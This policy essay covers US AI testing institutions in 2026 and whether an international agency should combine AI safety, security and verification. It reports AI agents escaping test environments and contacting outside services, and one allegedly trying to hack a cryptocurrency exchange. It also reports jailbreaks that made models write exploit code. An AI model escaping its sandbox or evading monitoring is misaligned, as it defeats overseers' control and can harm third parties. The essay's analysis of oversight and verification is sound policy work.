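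CAISI's mandate is narrower. It leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The statement mentions neither individual rights nor loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, which weakened the argument an official could have made in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a loss of control.

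Much of the new work concerned foreign AI. CAISI would compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden "backdoors" in adversaries' models, and follow international AI competition. It would also represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The US government might well see an international agency with real powers as a source of such regulation.

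Lutnick said that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He wanted a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards" (Washington AI Network, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Carvao (2025) found the announcement somewhat contradictory because it promised both to hold AI to national security standards and not to limit innovators by them. Others were relieved that the institute had survived. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" in a statement (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

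CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in autumn 2025, combined its older work on protection against misuse with newer work that has more to do with political competition. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

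Beijing has one more reason to distrust CAISI's findings because CAISI is under orders to secure American dominance of AI standards. However, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so sceptical researchers in another country could run similar tests.

| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Risks to individual rights |
| Added | Criminal misuse, closer work with defence and security bodies | Comparisons with adversaries' models, resistance to foreign regulation |
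| Kept | Tests for weapons and cyber misuse, research on loss of control | Tests for weapons and cyber misuse, voluntary agreements with developers |

### The executive order of June 2026

CAISI seemed to be growing in early May 2026, when it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the details from its website later that month without explanation.

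On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which officials would develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, rather than CAISI, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the standards institute that houses CAISI, but does not name CAISI itself.

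Under the order, developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. If a company planned to give its model to a few banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, government testers could start in early August, about two months before the public launch. The order rules out any compulsory licence or advance clearance.

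The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the order. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the framework voluntary in form but noted how much new machinery it created. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two had reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

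CAISI also stopped publishing its own reports. A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause publication while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In his letter, he argued that CAISI's research helps the companies that build models and tests, and he praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Secrecy would therefore weaken even the part of CAISI's mandate about competing with China.

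### The order that froze Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong protections against misuse. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic released it only to trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

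The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable's protections. Their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign hackers, who could use another model.

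Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Most users had to wait until 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

CAISI's researchers tested Anthropic's old and new protections and, according to the company, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's reports were on hold, so the public heard this assessment from Anthropic rather than from CAISI.

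The order also raised legal questions. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

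### GPT-5.6 and control from the White House

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, the first such request to an American company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June.

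CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that OpenAI had a "green light" for a wide release, and OpenAI released the model two days later. But a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

The official was right about the executive order. In practice, though, OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models, and it accepted a staggered release that it said it did not prefer. The White House and the Commerce Secretary had the influence, while CAISI supplied the technical evidence.

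CAISI was also short of money and stable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

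On 29 September that year, an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October, CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The White House also planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. An official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A bill to establish the centre in law, as OpenAI had proposed, passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A permanent centre would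 be harder to abolish, but a president might still be able to keep its findings private.

Some research still reaches the public through a private partner. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, though it keeps the test data private. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

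### The international network

The British and American institutes helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China did not join. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name, too, no longer included "safety". Britain became its coordinator.

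The network has no authority over companies. Its most useful work for a future agency is probably joint testing, in which several countries test the same model and compare results. In the first exercise, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the score. Later exercises examined how models behave in different languages and how AI agents behave, including whether the agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

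National institutes can get very different results from the same model if they use different test methods. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a test computer on each attempt. If British testers allow one attempt, they report a success rate of 10 per cent. If Japanese testers allow ten independent attempts and count any success, they report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A treaty that banned models scoring above 50 per cent would therefore allow this model under the British method but ban it under the Japanese one.

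Llama's weights were already public, so that exercise did not require sharing company secrets. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. This is the closest precedent for an international agency that tests unreleased models, but it involved two close allies and companies that took part voluntarily.

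### Access at home and sharing abroad

Officials in both countries say that working closely with national security bodies makes testers more effective. There is a good technical case for this, because testers assessing whether a model's advice would help somebody build a chemical weapon may need to consult weapons experts, and much of what those experts know is classified. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press also thought that a position closer to the president could bring the American centre more attention and money.

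Access has also grown. After its models became available again, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access, staff to work alongside government testers and a large amount of computing power. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the centre's security mission and how much from fear of another export-control order. An international agency could copy the mission but would have no export controls of its own to make a company cooperate.

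The objections mainly concern independence and secrecy. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Foreign governments would have even more reason to worry, because they cannot question American officials in Congress or sue for the documents.

If the NSA used a classified test to decide that a model was a covered frontier model, Kenya's institute could learn the verdict but might not be allowed to see the test. Britain, Canada and Australia, which already exchange intelligence with the United States under long-standing arrangements, might learn more. The network began with ten roughly equal members, but some could end up having to trust evidence that only the others can see.

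The June export-control order applied to every foreign person, so it could have kept out even the inner group. A British government tester would have needed an American licence to try Fable 5. An international agency with staff from many countries would face the same obstacle with every American model under such an order.

Britain's experience suggests that an institute with a security mission can still publish its findings. The AI Security Institute has also moved into the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, but it still publishes unwelcome findings about frontier models and describes its mission as informing "governments", in the plural. Publishing may be easier for Britain, though, because most of the leading companies it tests are American.

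Even Britain has promised to share its research only with allies. Kyle spoke of "shared security" and of the democratic world keeping its lead in AI, and that position would make it hard for the British institute to act as a neutral tester for China. The institutes could give an agency made up of friendly countries their test methods and overall scores while keeping the test questions secret, as Scale does.

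## Whether one agency could perform all three functions

A national testing institute can keep its test questions secret and share its scores with allies. An international agency that tested models, advised on protecting them and checked whether governments complied with a limit would hold much more sensitive information, and its members would include governments that distrust each other.

A critic of a single agency could argue that the three functions would interfere with each other. Safety work needs people who know how to test models, as many member countries as possible, published lessons, and companies that admit their mistakes. Security work needs vetted staff who share what they learn with almost nobody. Verification needs a legal right of entry, inspectors whom both rivals accept, and strict rules about what each government may see. If one agency did all three, a company would have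 to treat even a friendly safety tester as a possible witness against it, and perhaps as a spy. The company would probably tell the agency as little as it could, and all three functions would suffer.

### Powers and expertise

Safety advisers visit by invitation, whereas inspectors visit under a treaty. Combining advice with enforcement is hard, as American aviation officials learned in the 1970s. In 1975 the FAA asked pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes, but many were reluctant to report them to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing the lessons, and has received well over a million reports.

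AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet about safety incidents. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six of them and began a new internal process for reporting such problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The lawsuit may be justified, but other developers could conclude that it is safer to report less. They would have another reason to report less if an agency's safety staff worked alongside its inspectors.

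The three functions also require different skills. Someone who is good at finding out what a model can do may know little about how spies recruit employees or how to spot a forged record.

Safety and security have the most in common, and the IAEA budgets for them as one programme and verification as another. Nilsson says nuclear security and non-proliferation have different objectives and overlap mainly in the physical protection of nuclear material. But people can move between the two fields. Nilsson coordinated work in the IAEA's safeguards department before running the agency's security office.

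Vetting makes it harder to share staff, because only governments can grant security clearances. An American clearance that reassured a company in California would worry officials in Beijing. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had this problem in the 1990s, when many of them were on loan from national governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Later that year the Security Council replaced the inspection body with one that employed its own inspectors.

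Governments can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew approval for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed. If an AI agency used the same people to inspect data centres and test models, a government that barred them would also deprive the safety programme of its testers.

### Secrecy and membership

The IAEA restricts safeguards information much more tightly than safety information. Under the standard agreement that parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign, the Agency may not publish what it learns from safeguards or pass it to any state. It may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as necessary. It may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

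The Additional Protocol also requires the Agency to have a strict system for protecting commercial and industrial secrets, with rules on who can see what and what happens after a breach. The Board approves this system and reviews it periodically.

The Protocol also addresses conflicts between verification and security at the same site. A state can ask for "managed access", which restricts what inspectors see to protect its companies' secrets, its defences against theft or information that would help someone build a bomb. Inspectors must still be able to do their checks.

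Managed access would work fairly well for counting chips, because a company could cover its screens and let inspectors walk along the racks. It would work less well for checking a training run, because the code and records that inspectors need may be the company's most valuable secrets. This conflict is sharper for AI than for uranium, because an inspector who reads a training method can remember it and use it elsewhere, whereas learning how much uranium a plant holds doesn't give the inspector any of the material.

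An agency could restrict what its safety, security and verification staff share with one another. That would protect the information, but the agency would lose much of the benefit of combining the three functions.

Membership is another difficulty, because the countries that need each service differ. The IAEA has 180 member states, but only 98 countries belong to the nuclear safety convention and 137 to the amended convention on physical protection. Safeguards agreements cover 191 states, so at least 11 accept IAEA inspectors without being members.

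Almost any country could benefit from advice on testing a medical chatbot, but only a few have companies that could break a limit on frontier training. If all members voted on everything, countries without large data centres could decide how inspectors treated those in the United States and China. Those two countries would probably demand a veto. If the agency had a single board, that veto might extend to routine safety work that Kenya or Brazil wanted.

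### How the IAEA pays for each function

The IAEA spends far more on verification than on safety or security. According to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), verification gets €171.4 million, or 39 per cent, of the 2026 regular operating budget, most of which comes from compulsory contributions by member states. Safety and security together get €42.8 million, or 10 per cent. Salaries and benefits take up 74 per cent of the operating budget, so these shares roughly show how staff are divided among the functions.

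The next table separates safety from security. It leaves out shared management costs, capital projects and technical cooperation.

| Function | Regular budget, 2026 | Further money the IAEA needs from donors | Share that depends on donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | €30.4 million | €16.3 million | 35% |
| Security | €7.3 million | €43.0 million | 85% |
| Verification | €153.4 million | €38.5 million | 20% |

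Nuclear security therefore depends on voluntary contributions for about 85 per cent of its planned work. If donors paid nothing, verification would have 21 times as much money as security. This reliance on donors fits the Agency's limited legal role in security, but most of the programme could end if a few governments lost interest and stopped contributing.

An AI agency that copied this arrangement would probably rely on the United States, its allies or AI companies to pay for security advice. Other countries might then suspect that the advice served the donors' interests. Relying on donors would be even worse for verification, because a government could threaten to withdraw its money just before an inspection.

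Compulsory contributions are more dependable, but governments do not always pay them on time. The EU's diplomatic service complained in *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* that €124.2 million, nearly a third of the IAEA's regular assessment for 2025, was still outstanding. That is almost three times the IAEA's regular operating budget for safety and security.

The IAEA's members also refused to raise its budgets for 2026 and 2027 in line with inflation, which left it with €51 million less over the two years than it had proposed. Its Director General says the Agency already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. When a shared budget stays flat, an agency that needs more inspections has to find donors or take money from its other work. Separate bodies would protect a small programme from having to compete with others for money, but a separate security body might struggle to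 raise any.

### What three reports on OpenAI's pause would contain

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 illustrates the problem of secrecy. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training exercise found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused other work on its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested its defences. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the company's second pause in three months.

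A safety report would make public what the company got wrong. OpenAI had a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe. According to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case rested on two assumptions: the model had no way to reach the live internet, and if it did find one, monitoring would reveal it. The first assumption was wrong, but the second seems to have held, because EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's monitors caught the model. Other developers could learn from both facts without knowing how OpenAI's network works.

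Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run using reinforcement learning. An international safety body could collect these documents and compare their assumptions. It would also want to know whether OpenAI had found everything. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to requests for comment on this when Kahn wrote.

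A security report would leave out the exact settings that failed and any other weak points the new tests revealed. A gap that lets a model send messages out might also help a dishonest employee send out the model's weights. OpenAI's security staff, and perhaps the US government, would need the full report. Developers with similar systems might get an early warning so they could close the same gap before anyone described it publicly.

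In this case, OpenAI decided what to publish and released a technical account five days after the incident. Under its current rules, disagreements about disclosing an incident go to its Safety Advisory Group. An international agency responsible for both safety and security would have to settle such disagreements between its safety and security staff, and the company might not accept the decision.

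A verifier would have a different task. If the pause had been part of an agreement with China, Chinese officials would want proof that OpenAI had stopped, but they would not need to know how the model reached the internet. President Trump and President Xi agreed that week to share information on AI dangers, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", which would give Chinese officials good reason to ask for proof.

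The public accounts of the pause would not satisfy them. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but reports that it first stopped one training run and only later decided to pause the rest. Condon puts the decision to halt development on 25 September. If the hypothetical hall of 20,000 chips kept training from 20 to 25 September at 40 per cent of its rated speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

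It is also unclear exactly what stopped. An OpenAI employee wrote that all inference for the most capable models had stopped, while the company's report mentioned only inference in which models used tools. A treaty would have to define such terms in advance. The inspector would then need trustworthy records from every data centre that OpenAI owned or rented, because work paused at one site could have moved to another.

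In November, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began a limited test of how to share such information. OpenAI invited the four outside organisations to carry out assessments inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine attempts to control them. OpenAI agreed that the team could publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers should at least know what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

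*Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's rules for the assessors, which cover a secure place to work, conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. An international agency could sensibly have rules on the same subjects. But the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outsiders, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If a company is this cautious with assessors it chose itself, it would probably be more cautious with a team that included citizens of a rival state.

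### The case for one body

The readers of these reports would want different information, but much of the evidence would come from the same source. The network records that show what OpenAI's model did might also show whether any weights were transferred out of the facility and when training stopped. A single technical team could collect those records once, while with three agencies a company might have to protect three copies and explain them to three teams.

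The IAEA has sometimes worked this way. In September 2022 it sent safety, security and safeguards staff together to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces were occupying. Even one visit was hard to arrange because the team had to cross a front line. The team examined the damage, checked safety and security systems and carried out safeguards work.

Combining the functions also keeps an agency useful when inspections stop. Four months after field verification in Iran stopped, the IAEA told its Board that its emergency centre was working around the clock.

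A shared administration also saves money. Policy, management and administration cost the IAEA €94.6 million in 2026, more than twice its regular operating budget for safety and security. Three AI agencies would each need lawyers, accountants and secure computers, and a small agency could spend much of its money on these before it tested any models.

The best technical reason for combining safety with verification is that test results should help set the limits that inspectors check. Nuclear inspectors can use the same figure for decades for how much uranium a bomb requires, but a limit on training compute goes out of date as algorithms improve. If testers discovered that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could do what had taken 10²⁴, inspectors would need to know quickly.

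However, using test results this way could make testing harder. A developer that expects a high score to bring stricter limits has a reason to withhold its best model or make it look less capable. Voluntary testing might then not be enough, and the agency would need either evaluators inside the company who could see what it was holding back or a right to test its models.

Supporters of a single agency can also argue that governments would accept inspections in return for help. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme has €129.1 million for 2026, including about €35 million for human health, which covers cancer care, and €18 million for food and agriculture. This aid gives countries without nuclear power a reason to join the Agency and help pay for its inspectors.

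An AI agency could offer computing power, training for regulators and help with testing, though this would do little to win over the United States or China. Recognising each other's safety tests might interest them more, since it could help their companies sell abroad, but they could arrange that without accepting inspections.

### How far the IAEA's example goes

Defenders of a single agency can point out that the IAEA already houses all three functions under separate legal regimes. A country can join the nuclear safety convention without accepting every rule on security, and working for the IAEA does not give a safety adviser an inspector's right of entry. An AI agency could likewise put each function under a separate agreement with its own members and confidentiality rules.

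The IAEA's example is good evidence that the three functions can share a headquarters. It does not establish that one agency could have strong powers in all three, because the IAEA has strong inspection powers only in verification. A government might cooperate much less if it had to show the same organisation both its nuclear material and its detailed plans for guarding that material.

The IAEA also had time to build up its work, since nearly four decades passed between its founding and the nuclear safety convention. An AI agency that began with all three functions would have to win the trust of companies, security services and rival governments at once.

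Separate legal regimes do not stop a dispute in one area from spreading to another. When Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in 2025, one of its complaints was that the agency had not condemned the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Iranian officials were judging the organisation as a whole, not only its inspections.

### Several linked bodies

Even in the nuclear field, the IAEA does not handle all verification. When governments agreed in 1996 to ban nuclear tests, they set up a separate organisation in Vienna to prepare for verifying the ban. Separate bodies can still share some costs. These two work in the same complex, whose common services cost the IAEA €36.1 million a year.

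Nuclear plant operators founded their own association, WANO, in 1989 after Chernobyl. Its members review each other's plants and keep the detailed findings confidential, so an operator can admit a weakness without telling every government. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have had a joint agency since 1991 that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. It works alongside the IAEA, which also inspects both countries.

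AI could have a similar set of bodies. A body open to every country would develop tests and publish lessons. Developers and their governments could share threat warnings in a smaller security forum, and countries that accepted limits on training would belong to a verification body. Belfield has also proposed dividing AI work between institutions, as have Ho and colleagues, though their divisions differ from this one.

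The linked bodies would need common definitions and a rule for passing on information. If a company reported an incident like the one in September to the safety body, that body might have to warn the security forum within a day. It would tell the verification body only if the incident involved a treaty limit. The company could store the underlying records securely and let each body ask only the questions its agreement allows. Some of the confidential methods that researchers have proposed for checking compliance with training limits might help with this.

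Linked bodies could still miss problems. If an agent escaped, safety staff might treat it as a network fault and security staff might treat it as a misbehaving model, so each might expect the other to investigate. The bodies might also recommend incompatible changes. For example, a safety expert might want detailed records of everything a model does, while a security expert might worry that those records would help a thief.

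One organisation could reasonably handle both safety and security standards, as long as it did not collect lists of each company's weak points. Experts in the two fields already run similar tests, and an escaped model would concern both. Verification between rivals would be better handled by a separate organisation at first, because it needs a smaller membership, stricter rules on information and a right of entry that many countries would not accept just to get safety advice. The two organisations could still share testing methods, and perhaps a technical service at each data centre.

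### Kozyulin's objection

Some critics doubt that any such agency could work, however governments divided its functions. Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely. He said calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable, but people making them had to explain how a ban would be verified. He considered verification "practically impossible" from a technical standpoint.

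Kozyulin's reasons were that the most advanced work may be secret and that AI has very many users, often has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly, and can be built into many other systems. He also thought the Pentagon's position mattered, because the American military understood how hard it was to control something that developed so fast.

He is largely right about finished models. A ban on using AI for some purpose would be just as hard to check, because an inspector could not easily tell which AI model is inside a drone. But the number of users matters much less for a limit on training, at least while frontier models need large data centres. Secrecy is a more serious objection to such a limit, since a military site might refuse inspectors.

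Kozyulin's reasons mostly concern verification. AI's rapid spread to many users is a good argument for common safety tests, which become more useful as more people use the same models, and for protecting weights before anyone copies them. An agency that could not verify a ban could still do both. But if governments had created it mainly to verify the ban, failing to do so might discredit its other work, which is another reason to keep verification separate.

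### Which arguments depend on the nuclear comparison

The argument about secrecy does not depend on the nuclear comparison, because an inspector who understands a training method already knows something valuable to a competitor. The concern about honest reporting does not depend on it either, since OpenAI's disclosures and California's lawsuit already give developers a reason to be careful about what they report. On the other side, the need to update limits after new tests comes from the way AI develops, and the nuclear case offers little guidance on it.

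The hope that states would accept inspections in exchange for help rests largely on nuclear history. The IAEA could offer medical and agricultural technology that many countries lacked, but the leading AI powers can mostly supply themselves. The belief that separate legal regimes would be enough to keep the functions apart is also based on the IAEA, which has never had to verify limits on its most powerful members' weapons programmes.

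The IAEA's budget is a poor guide to what an AI agency would spend. Nuclear verification is expensive partly because inspectors travel constantly and maintain equipment at many sites. An AI agency might check a few dozen data centres with automatic monitors, while safety testing could require huge amounts of computing power for each new model. Safety could then become the most expensive function. The IAEA's budget is more useful as a warning about relying on voluntary contributions, which a government can stop without leaving the agency.
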